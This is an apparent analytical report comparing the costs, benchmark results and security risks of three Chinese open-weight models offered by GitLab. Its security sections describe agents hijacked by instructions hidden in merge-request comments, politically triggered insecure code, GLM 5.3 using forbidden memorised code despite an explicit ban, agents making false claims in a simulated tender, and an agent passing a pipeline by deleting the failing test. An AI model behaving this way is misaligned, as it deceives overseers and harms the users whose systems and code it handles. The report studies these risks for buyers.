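| Kimi K3 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| GLM 5.3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

If the default model repairs a pipeline in 13 calls, GLM 5.3 can use up to 32 calls and MiniMax M3 up to 52 before they cost more. Kimi K3 has to finish in 11, because it must use about 9% fewer calls than the default to break even. Against the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5, all three limits are lower, and K3 has to use 43% fewer calls.

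### The cost of checking failures

The call counts and success rates in this example are invented. A team wants agents to repair its failed pipelines, and somebody has to notice when a proposed repair is wrong. That takes a developer ten minutes, at $90 an hour, so each failure costs $15 of working time. (Somebody also has to approve each good repair, but that cost is the same for every model.)

| Model | Calls per attempt | Chance of success | Credits per success | Failures per success | Total with checking |
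|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 80% | $6.25 | 0.25 | $10.00 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 85% | $5.82 | 0.18 | $8.47 |
| GLM 5.3 | 16 | 75% | $4.27 | 0.33 | $9.27 |
| MiniMax M3 | 20 | 50% | $5.00 | 1.00 | $20.00 |

Counting only credits, every new model costs less per success than the default, and GLM 5.3 is the cheapest. When the developer's time is included, Kimi K3 is the cheapest, even though it has the highest price per call. M3 then costs twice as much as the default. Compared with the default, M3 saves $1.25 in credits per success but fails 0.75 more times, so it is cheaper only if a failure takes less than about 67 seconds to spot. For GLM 5.3, the limit is about 16 minutes. A small difference in success rates can therefore outweigh a large difference in price, unless software checks the results.

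The assumption that retries are independent also makes unreliable models look better than they are. Together AI, which sells access to open models, reports that GLM 5.3 solved 69.0% of the demanding software tasks in DeepSWE at the first attempt. If each retry had the same chance of success, two attempts would solve about 90% and four about 99%, but the measured figures were 81.1% and 87.6%. When GLM 5.3 failed a task the first time, its second attempt succeeded only about 39% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was about 30%.

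This is probably because tasks differ in difficulty. When a model fails a task, the task is usually one of the harder ones, and trying again doesn't make it easier. The formula works for a single task with a known chance of success, but it underestimates the cost when used with an average success rate for a mixed batch. After a failure or two, switching to another model or a person makes more sense than paying for more retries.

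### Paying by the call and paying by the token

A company that buys K3 directly from Moonshot AI pays $3 per million tokens of new input, 30 cents for cached input and $15 for output. GitLab's customers pay 55 cents for a call of any length. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of output, which cost 1.5 cents, the input has to account for the other 53.5 cents before the two prices meet:

| Share of the input that comes from the cache | Input tokens at which a K3 call costs 55 cents |
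|---|---|
| None | 178,000 |
| 50% | 324,000 |
| 90% | 939,000 |
| 96% | 1.31 million, which exceeds the context window |

Caching therefore affects the cost of a call more than anything else does. When more than about 92% of the input is cached, even a call that fills the context window costs less than 55 cents with an answer of that length. Coding agents reach such shares because each call repeats nearly all of the previous one. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code vs. Kimi Code CLI* reports a cache hit rate of 96% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, in Moonshot's agent program.

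Suppose K3 repairs the misspelt `datte` in six calls and the log has the maximum length of 37,000 tokens. Reading the log costs 11 cents the first time and about 4 cents in total for the four cached repeats. Output adds 4.5 cents at 500 tokens per call. The repair uses about 20 cents' worth of tokens, plus a few cents for the instructions, and GitLab charges $3.30 for it.

The difference also covers the software that runs the agent, so it isn't all profit, and what GitLab itself pays for the models is unknown. At the developers' list prices, a step with 48,000 tokens of input, 90% of it cached, and 500 tokens of output costs about 3.5 cents with K3, 2 cents with GLM 5.3 and half a cent with M3. GitLab's prices are about 16, 10 and 27 times as high, respectively. M3 is the cheapest per call but has the largest markup over the developer's list price.

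As with GitLab's earlier rates, a price that ignores length suits customers who make a few very large calls. They include a developer who returns to a long conversation after lunch, when the host has dropped the cached text and has to process everything again. Agents that take many short steps lose out, and most of GitLab's flows probably belong there. (GitLab reduced the number of requests it bills for in November, which helps them.)

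Long reasoning within a single call also adds nothing to the customer's bill. About 37,000 tokens of K3's output would cost 55 cents on their own. The customer therefore has a reason to want maximum effort, while GitLab has a reason to choose less if it pays its host by the token. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that GLM 5.3 runs at maximum effort unless the software sets a lower level.

The same comparison of agent programs shows how much the billing method can change the price gap between models. Across three coding tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro took 185 turns per task, and Claude Fable 5.2, at its second-highest effort setting, took 95. A turn is roughly one call. At token prices, the Kimi model cost $2.94 per task and the Claude model $15.47, more than five times as much. If GitLab charged for those turns at its rates for Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5.1, the tasks would cost about $102 and $158.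 The Kimi model would then be only about a third cheaper, because it takes more and smaller turns, and the charge per turn doesn't depend on the turn's size.

### What Artificial Analysis measured

Artificial Analysis publishes an average cost per task for the tests in its Intelligence Index. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* explains that the company calculates this cost from the token counts each model's provider reports, the provider's prices and the model's typical cache hit rate. The averages include failed attempts. They are costs per attempt at token prices, so they don't translate directly into credits.

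At K3's launch in July, Artificial Analysis put its cost at $0.94 per task, close to GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04 and about half of Claude Opus 4.8 at $1.80. K3 cost more than other open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 ($0.32) and DeepSeek V4 Pro ($0.04). Some closed models were also cheaper. In another comparison that month, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.21 and Grok 4.5 at $0.31.

Artificial Analysis changed the index between these versions, so the costs below are comparable only along a row:

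| Version of the index | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.3 | MiniMax M3 | A closed rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | $0.94 | – | – | Claude Opus 4.8: $1.80 |
| August | $0.84 | $0.68 | – | Claude Opus 5: $2.34 |
| 4.3 | $2.00 | $2.01 | $0.51 | Claude Sonnet 5, high effort: $1.79 |
| 5.0.2 (November) | – | $5.01 | $1.29 | – |

In the August figures reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, K3 and GLM 5.3 both scored 60, three points behind Opus 5, at roughly a third of its cost.

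The results from version 4.3 are less favorable to them. According to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*, a typical mix of tokens costs 41% less with GLM 5.3 than with Sonnet 5, yet GLM 5.3 cost 12% more per task. It wrote 71,000 output tokens per task, compared with 44,000 for Sonnet 5, and took more than twice as long. The extra work produced better results, with a score of 45 against 32, so GLM 5.3 may well be the better purchase even though each attempt cost more.

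M3 has the clearest saving in that version. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort) vs. MiniMax-M3* gives M3 a score of 30 at $0.51 per task and Sonnet 5 a score of 32 at $1.79. Their outputs were similar in length, so extra text didn't offset M3's low price. On GDPval-AA, the test of professional tasks, M3 and Sonnet 5 scored nearly the same (1,304 and 1,308). M3 was weaker at automating office software (21% against 32%) and at work in a terminal, where both did badly.

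Even this saving depends on the effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs Claude Sonnet 5* puts Sonnet 5 at low effort at $0.51 per task, the same as M3. In the coding comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort cost $2.89 per task and scored 53, while Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $2.94 and scored 49. At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 cost $44.22 and scored 56. A company that pays by the token and finds a closed model too expensive may benefit more from lowering the model's effort setting than from replacing the model. GitLab's customers would benefit only to the extent that lower effort also means fewer calls.

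### GLM 5.3's tokens and MiniMax M3's attempts

Z.ai advertised GLM 5.3 as token-efficient. *GLM-5.3* reports that the model, at high effort, solved 31.4% of tasks on the company's private Code Bench, using about 50,000 output tokens per task. Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting solved 29.5% and used more than twice as many tokens.

At maximum effort, GLM 5.3 solved 34.5% of tasks, using about 75,000 tokens per task. Verdent, a company that makes coding tools, reports 23.4% and 96,000 tokens for GLM-5.2. Dividing tokens by success rate gives about 410,000 tokens per solved task for GLM-5.2, 217,000 for GLM 5.3 at maximum effort and 159,000 at high effort. Going from high to maximum effort raised GLM 5.3's success rate by three percentage points but used 50% more tokens per task.

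This is real progress over GLM-5.2 on Z.ai's own tasks, but GLM 5.3 still writes more tokens than some closed rivals. It wrote more than Sonnet 5 in Artificial Analysis' tests, and on DeepSWE it wrote 80,000 tokens per task, compared with 60,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

M3 showed its persistence in MiniMax's own test, where several models had to speed up a matrix multiplication routine on Nvidia's Hopper processors, starting from a code skeleton that didn't work. M3 worked for about 24 hours and raised hardware utilization from 7.6% to 71.3% of peak. It produced its best version on attempt 145 of 147, while most other models stopped after a few dozen attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 finished slightly behind M3 with far fewer attempts.

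MiniMax presented this as evidence of stamina, which is fair, since a model that stops early never finds the better solution. But each additional attempt also adds to the bill. At GitLab's rates, M3 can make about 7.3 times as many calls as Opus 4.7 for the same money. If both models needed the same number of calls per attempt, M3's 147 attempts would cost as much as about 20 by Opus, so M3 would be cheaper only if Opus needed more than that.

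### Counting steps on hard tasks

The most useful measurements for GitLab's customers are counts of an agent's steps. DeepSWE records them for 113 feature requests from real open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, a research group, all current leaderboard entries use the same simple agent program, mini-SWE-agent, and each model attempts the full set four times. A run that exceeds the time limit or the context window counts as a failure.

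Together AI gives the steps for GLM 5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. theanonymousone (2026), in *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models*, reproduced the leaderboard of 20 June, with figures for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. For M3 there is *MiniMax-M3 on DeepSWE* (2026), a single run through the 113 tasks on 2 June, the day after the model's launch. If each step is one call, GitLab's rates for calls of ordinary length give these costs:

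| Model | Tasks solved | Steps per attempt | Price per call | Cost per attempt | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 69.0% | 124 | 20 cents | $25 | $36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 61 | 75 cents | $46 | $63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67% | 82 | $1.00 | $82 | $122 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70% | 88 | $1.67 | $147 | $210 |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.3% | 325 | 12.5 cents | $41 | $306 |

GLM 5.3 took twice as many steps as Sol but cost 43% less per solved task. It could have taken about 3.6 times as many steps as Sol before losing its cost advantage. The saving per attempt at token prices was similar, with GLM 5.3 costing $3.99 and Sol $8.37. However, GLM 5.3 was slower, averaging 35 minutes to Sol's 19.

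M3 has the lowest price per call in the table and the highest cost per solved task. The $306 figure is rough, because M3's step count is a median while the others are averages, and the run took place when the model was very new. Raising the run's limits increased the number of solved tasks from 15 to 19, which would not change the comparison much. These costs also assume that GitLab's agents take as many steps as mini-SWE-agent, and they may well need fewer.

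Snorkel AI (2026) found quite different results on another set of hard tasks. M3 solved 21.1%, K3 20.2% and Claude Opus 4.7 18.1%, and their output cost $0.09, $0.84 and $2.53 per task. On these numbers, M3 solves about as many tasks as K3 at about a ninth of the cost. But Snorkel AI counted only output tokens, and Bai and colleagues found that input accounts for most of the cost of coding agents. With success rates this low, the token cost is also small compared with the cost of checking failed attempts. M3 fails 3.7 times for every success, so at $15 per failure, checking costs $56 per solved task, compared with $68 for Opus.

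### Sending easy work to cheaper models

The case for cheap models is much stronger on easy tasks, where nearly every model succeeds. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a test of real software problems that the company has since archived, GLM 5.3 solved 95.4% at $0.34 per problem and K3 solved 93.4% at $0.76. Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0% at $1.29 and Claude Fable 5 solved 95.0% at $2.05. Per solved problem, GLM 5.3 cost about $0.36 and Opus 5 about $1.33. A team that runs only such tasks would gain little from the more expensive models.

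This saving doesn't require open weights. In the same test, the closed model GPT-5.6 Terra matched GLM 5.3's success rate at $0.40. SWE-bench (2025) had found a similar pattern a year earlier, when it compared three sizes of GPT-5 in the same agent program. GPT-5-mini scored about five percentage points lower than the full-size GPT-5 at a far lower price. GPT-5-nano cost roughly half as much as mini but also performed half as well, so by the formula its cost per success was about the same, with many more failures to check.

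A company that can't tell in advance which tasks are easy can try the cheap model first and use a stronger one if it fails. Counting only credits, this saves money if one cheap attempt costs less than the cheap model's chance of success times the stronger model's expected cost. In the invented example, an attempt by M3 costs $2.50 and has a 50% chance of avoiding $6.25 of work by Sonnet 4.6. That avoids an average of $3.13 of Sonnet's work, so trying M3 first saves about 63 cents per task.

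The stronger model receives the harder tasks, so it will succeed less often than usual, which reduces that saving. If a developer has to find M3's failures, checking adds an average of $7.50 per task, several times the saving. The method therefore suits work where software can detect failures. Pipeline repair nearly qualifies because the repaired pipeline either passes or fails, but an agent can also make it pass by deleting the failing test.

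For coding work with good tests, the evidence supports replacing Claude Opus or GPT-5.6 Sol with GLM 5.3, which is cheaper on both easy and hard tasks even after counting its extra steps. K3 is a reasonable substitute for Opus where quality matters more. In August, Ruby on Rails (2026) tested models on tasks in its own web framework, and K3 passed 57 of 63 runs while Opus 5 passed 58. At GitLab's prices, K3 could use about 1.6 times as many calls as Opus 5 and still cost no more per success. Compared with the September default, K3 saves money only if it finishes in fewer calls or fails less often, and GitLab has published neither figure.

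MiniMax M3 is the hardest of the three models to match to a type of work. It was level with Sonnet 4.6 on Artificial Analysis' professional tasks in June, so it should be good enough for summaries, planning notes and simple questions in the chat, which take few calls and cause little harm when they go wrong. GitLab recommends it for routine, high-volume work, and on short jobs customers probably do benefit from the full fourfold difference in price. The DeepSWE run is a good reason not to use it for long ones.

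## Chinese models on American servers: what hosting settles

Fireworks AI runs Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and MiniMax M3 for GitLab, so customers' code doesn't go to the three Chinese developers. That answers one common objection to Chinese models. The hosting doesn't change how the models behave, because Fireworks runs the same weights that anyone can download. It also doesn't address concerns about how the developers made them. On 8 September 2026, nine days before GitLab's announcement, three US security agencies accused all three developers of copying from American models on an industrial scale.

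### Where the code goes

A company that calls Kimi K3 through Moonshot AI's own service sends its code to Moonshot, so it has to trust Moonshot and any authority that can give Moonshot orders. If the company uses the model through GitLab instead, Moonshot doesn't receive the code and can't hand it over. The weights can't pass the code on by themselves either, since a model only returns text.

The software around a model acts on the text the model produces. If an agent is allowed to run commands and reach the internet, that text could make it send a file to an outside address, whether the model is Chinese or American. The sandbox and the agent's permissions protect against this, wherever the model is hosted.

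### Hijacked agents

An attacker can exploit those permissions by hiding instructions in something the agent will read, such as a comment on a merge request. If the agent follows them as though they came from its user, the attacker has hijacked it.

Much of the concern about Chinese models dates from 2025, when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three DeepSeek models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on the most secure of the three were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. DeepSeek R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, versus 4% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

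DeepSeek made none of GitLab's three models, and a Z.ai model did much better a year later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a simulated office in which the agent worked with emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers planted attacks in each of these to try to make the agent carry out one of four harmful tasks. For each task and location, they used the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. In a second test, a program kept devising new attacks for one of the tasks. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of these than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models.

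The set-up was close to GitLab's, because CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. The result is encouraging for GLM 5.3 but is only indirect evidence. GLM 5.3 has the same base model, but Z.ai changed its post-training, and post-training strongly affects which instructions a model obeys. An office inbox also differs from a code repository. The report covered the older Kimi K2.6 but not K3, which came out a week later, or M3.

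### Hidden triggers and insecure code

A model might also write less secure code when certain words appear in its instructions. The American security company CrowdStrike found this in DeepSeek-R1. Its paper *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 coding tasks, each combined with 121 versions of an irrelevant detail about the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike sent every combination five times, or 30,250 prompts per model. A second language model graded the security of the code, and was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code when checked against 85 human ratings.

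With no added detail in the prompt, 19% of R1's answers had security flaws, compared with 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. Each version of the added detail produced 250 answers, so the Tibet version produced 68 flawed ones, about 20 more than expected at the baseline rate. With 121 versions, chance alone could produce a few differences of that size. But mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet all made the code significantly less secure, which is harder to explain by chance.

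CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained the model to sabotage anyone. It suggests that training R1 to follow the Communist Party's positions taught it to associate those groups with something bad, and that this affected its code. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the task in detail in its reasoning. The researchers tested the raw weights, so the same refusals would occur on an American host.

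The study shows that such an effect can exist in open-weight models, but it is not direct evidence about K3, GLM 5.3 or M3. Customers can run a small version of the test by giving a model the same tasks with and without their clients' names. This makes the most sense for companies that work for Taiwanese, Tibetan or Uyghur organisations.

### Breaking explicit instructions

One worrying result does concern a model that GitLab offers, GLM 5.3. The security firm Irregular tested how well the model follows instructions and explicitly forbade it to output code reproduced from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular advised companies to test how reliably the model obeys restrictions before giving it more access or autonomy.

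This matters for pipeline repair, where a team might forbid the agent to make a pipeline pass by deleting the failing test.

Agents can be dishonest whether they run on Chinese or American models. Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people or pushed against their limits, according to The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*. In one experiment, agents competed for contracts in a simulated tender. The Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models made at least one false claim in 84% to 88% of sessions, and American models did no better, according to Digital Trends' *Chinese AI agents are learning the same bad habits*. A company worried about dishonest agents therefore gains little by choosing a model based on its nationality, and still needs to check the agent's work.

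### Political bias

The evidence of political bias is stronger, and it covers K3. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts supporting various claims. A control experiment compared ordinary political claims with factually grounded claims critical of China. The Chinese models other than GLM-5.2 were far less likely to write the critical posts, with drops of 55 to 78 percentage points, including 64 for K3.

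Some of K3's drop may come from Moonshot's service rather than the model, because Moonshot's own interface blocked 55 of 200 prompts. Fireworks doesn't have to use that filter, so K3 might be somewhat more willing to answer there. But much of the bias is probably in the weights. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) supports this for two other Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, by identifying an internal feature in them that corresponds to agreement with Chinese government positions.

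The only test that covers MiniMax is older and smaller, and it came long before M3. The media-rating company NewsGuard tested five Chinese models, including one from MiniMax, on ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports that the five repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60% of the time in English.

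This bias will rarely affect a pipeline repair. It could matter when an agent writes help text, a list of countries or a filter for users' comments. The Decoder reports that Boox, a maker of e-book readers, switched its AI assistant to a Chinese model. The assistant began blocking the term "Winnie the Pooh" and denied the Uyghur genocide, and Boox went back to an OpenAI model after complaints.

### Distillation

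In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. To improve a coding model, for example, a developer could give the teacher thousands of bug reports, record its fixes, and train the student to produce similar ones. Generating these examples costs far less than hiring experts to write them, and the process doesn't transfer the teacher's weights to the student. AI companies often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

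American companies had complained about this for months. In February, Anthropic said Chinese labs had conducted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Lawfare reports. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) lists Moonshot and MiniMax among the companies OpenAI and Anthropic named. The White House made a similar accusation in April.

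The September advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but accuse these companies of using proxies to get around regional restrictions, breaking terms of use, and making distillation the core of their development. They believe the Chinese government probably knew about this.

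The agencies accuse Moonshot of extracting "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3, one of the models GitLab hosts. They say MiniMax copied from Claude and Gemini models in late 2025 to improve M2, an earlier model than M3, and tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product. According to Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they accuse Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. That timing would fit GLM 5.3, which came out in August.

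Outsiders can't check most of this, and parts of the advisory are careless. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after that period, and R1 came out in January 2025. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may download. These slips don't refute the main accusation. Anthropic and OpenAI can see the traffic to their own models and had reported much the same thing, although both also compete with the companies they accuse.

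*Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that none of the six companies immediately answered Bloomberg's request for comment. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, including American ones. The National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026) also reports the ministry's argument that American developers have themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models, and that Washington therefore applies a double standard. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the US used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

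The double-standard argument has some merit, but it doesn't account for consent. Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax publish their weights for others to use within the licence terms, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models under terms that forbid using them to build competitors. The ministry's reply, as reported, doesn't address the alleged fake accounts and proxies, which are the hardest part to defend.

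The case against the practice is also economic. Just Security points out that American labs spend billions on computing for training and try to earn it back through subscriptions and access fees. If the agencies are right, GitLab's customers get some of the benefit of that spending through the Chinese models without paying for it, even when the models run on American servers.

It also gives customers a practical reason to be careful about depending on these models. White House adviser Michael Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves, Axios reports. Better detection could slow the development of K3's successors, though it wouldn't make K3's published weights any worse.

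### Skill at attacking software

Governments also worry about how well these models can break into computers, because a developer can't withdraw weights after publishing them. This concern is separate from whether a model is safe to use on a company's own code.

Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM 5.3 in controlled environments while it held back the weights for safety tests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Z.ai's own tests, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known security flaws. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. GLM 5.3 did much worse than Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn a known flaw into a working attack. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives scores of 54.4% and 78.0%, respectively.

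Kimi K3 lagged well behind the leading models in a joint test by two government institutes, Britain's UK AISI and America's CAISI. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32% on ExploitBench and never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target. The institutes also tested it on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got about halfway on average but completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack.

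| Tester and measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | GLM 5.3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and CAISI: ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | – | – |
| UK AISI and CAISI: ExploitBench tasks with the most serious result | 0 of 41 | – | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| UK AISI and CAISI: average step reached on the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | – | 28.5 of 32 |
| Z.ai: ExploitBench score | – | – | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
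| Anthropic: complete attacks on ExploitBench | – | – | 50 of 410 | 56 of 410 (Mythos Preview) |
| Irregular: attack scenarios completed at least once | – | – | 3 of 13 | 9 of 10 (GPT-6 Astra, on a different set) |

The ExploitBench scores for K3 and GLM 5.3 in the table are not directly comparable. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai combined everything the model achieved on a task across three revisions, which raises the score.

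Anthropic's figures come from Kumari (2026), *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and argues that publishing such weights is dangerous, so it had no obvious reason to understate the model's abilities. But it compared GLM 5.3 with Mythos Preview, which is older than Mythos 5. The US standards institute NIST put GLM 5.3 only about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Of the two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 is clearly the stronger at cyberattacks in these tests.

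GLM 5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks, and K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks the institutes set. Fewer refusals can be convenient for a GitLab customer that wants to test its own software. But the models' skill at such attacks also makes an agent more dangerous if it is hijacked or ignores instructions, which is another reason to keep its permissions narrow.

### What a buyer may do

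The September advisory imposes no duties on companies that use the models. Its three main recommendations are that American AI developers detect distillation, alter their answers to suspected distillers and share information. Shepard reported that US lawmakers were considering penalties for Chinese companies that copy unfairly. Such penalties could still affect buyers, for example if a host could no longer pay for a commercial licence.

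Z.ai is also on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the company. The department added it in January 2025, when it was known as Zhipu. The listing doesn't forbid running weights that Z.ai has published, and GitLab's customers don't send the company anything.

Public bodies face stricter rules. The defence authorisation act for 2026 bars DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems, and Texas and several other states banned DeepSeek from government devices in 2025. These bans can expand to cover other Chinese developers. A public agency or defence contractor should check the current rules and its own contracts before allowing any of the three models, even on American servers.

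Private companies face no comparable general ban, and large American firms offer some of these models. Amazon offers GLM 5.3, and Microsoft's Foundry platform gives customers access to K3 through Fireworks. Microsoft was reportedly testing K3 as well. The Associated Press reported in September that K3 was making inroads in the US (*China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, carried by Broadband Breakfast, 2026). This adoption suggests big companies consider the legal risk manageable. It is weaker evidence that the models behave well, because a company that resells a model doesn't have to merge the code the model writes.

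### The decision for a regulated firm

A bank or insurer has some good reasons to use the models through GitLab. Its code stays with American suppliers, and the retention terms are stricter than for several of the best closed models. Open weights also let outsiders test a model without the developer's cooperation, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. If GitLab drops a model, the customer can still run the same weights elsewhere, although this would be expensive for K3.

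If the bank ran the model itself, it would have more control but also more work. The eWeek article *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that a company running its own model has to manage access, logging, monitoring and security testing. With the hosted version, GitLab and Fireworks do part of this work, but the bank still has to decide what an agent may do and who checks the result.

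The main argument against this choice is that the bank would have little evidence to justify it. The hijacking test with reassuring results covered GLM-5.2, not GLM 5.3, and GitLab hasn't published its assessment of the three developers. The bank would also have to explain to its auditors why it uses a model whose developer the US government accuses of large-scale copying.

The savings may not pay for that work. If the review takes 40 hours at $90 an hour, it costs $3,600. GLM 5.3 saves 30 cents a call compared with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so recovering that cost would take 12,000 calls, assuming both models need the same number of calls for a task. Compared with the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5, it would take about 32,000. A bank with thousands of developers could make that many calls within weeks. It could start by using GLM 5.3 for repairs that a person reviews, without giving it access to passwords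 or live systems. For a small regulated firm, switching to a newer Claude Sonnet is probably an easier way to save money.

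## October to December 2026: new defaults, new prices and newer models

By mid-November the three open-weight models still cost the same per call as in September, but they were a worse bargain because GitLab's default model was now cheaper. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had become the default for the chat, code review and most other agent features. The usual default in September was Claude Sonnet 4.6. A credit buys 2 calls to Sonnet 4.6 and 3.2 to Sonnet 5.5, so the price of a call to the default model fell from 50 cents to 31.

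| Model | Calls per credit | Calls for each call by the September default | Calls for each call by the November default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1.82 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| GLM 5.3 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 8 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

M3 went from four times as many calls per credit as the default model to 2.5 times as many, and K3 went from 9% fewer than the default to 43% fewer. GitLab's September claim remains literally true because Sonnet 4.6 is still sold at its old rate, but few customers now have a reason to choose it.

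The open-weight models also have less room for extra calls. If Sonnet 5.5 repairs a pipeline in 13 calls and all the models succeed equally often, M3 can use up to 32 calls without costing more than Sonnet, GLM 5.3 up to 20, and K3 up to seven.

Customers who left their settings at "GitLab default" got the lower price automatically. A company that fixed its agents to Sonnet 4.6 for its audit records still pays 50 cents a call.

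### Closed models at the same rates

Several closed models now match the open-weight ones on price. These are some of the rates in GitLab's price list of 24 November:

| Model | Calls per credit | Price per call | End of promotional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 8 | 12.5 cents | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8 | 12.5 cents | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | 8 | 12.5 cents | – |
| Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash | 6.7 | 15 cents | 31 December, then about 30 cents |
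| GLM 5.3 | 5 | 20 cents | – |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, up to 272,000 tokens | 5 | 20 cents | – |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, above 272,000 tokens | 3.33 | 30 cents | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, up to 272,000 tokens | 2.86 | 35 cents | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.86 | 35 cents | 30 November, then about 75 cents |
| Kimi K3 | 1.82 | 55 cents | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.35 | 74 cents | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, up to 272,000 tokens | 1.33 | 75 cents | 21 November, then about $1 |

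(The list still had the promotional rate for GPT-5.6 Sol three days after the promotion's stated end.)

Haiku 5.5 is the hardest model for M3 to compete with. In September, a company that wanted calls at 12.5 cents could prefer M3 to GPT-5.6 Luna because OpenAI's model came with limited data retention by the vendor. GitLab attaches the same warning to GPT-6 Luna, but not to Haiku 5.5. The case for choosing M3 over Haiku 5.5 therefore depends on quality, and GitLab has published no test comparing the two.

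GLM 5.3 remains more competitive. GPT-6.1 Terra matches its price only on calls of up to 272,000 tokens, and it carries the retention warning. GPT-6.1 Sol is a stronger competitor. On the DeepSWE coding tasks, GLM 5.3 cost about $36 per solved task at GitLab's rates, while GPT-5.6 Sol cost $63, or about $84 now that its promotion has ended. If GPT-6.1 Sol matches its predecessor's success rate and number of steps, it will cost about $29 per solved task. That would make it cheaper than GLM 5.3 for hard tasks, at least for customers who can accept OpenAI's retention terms.

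K3's position has worsened most. In September, 18 closed models cost less per call than K3 for agent work. Now that Gemini 4 Argon's promotion is over, the number is 24 for calls of ordinary length. Even Claude Opus, the model family K3 most plausibly replaces, has come down in price. K3 gave about 1.65 times as many calls per credit as Opus 5 but gives only 1.35 times as many as Opus 5.5.

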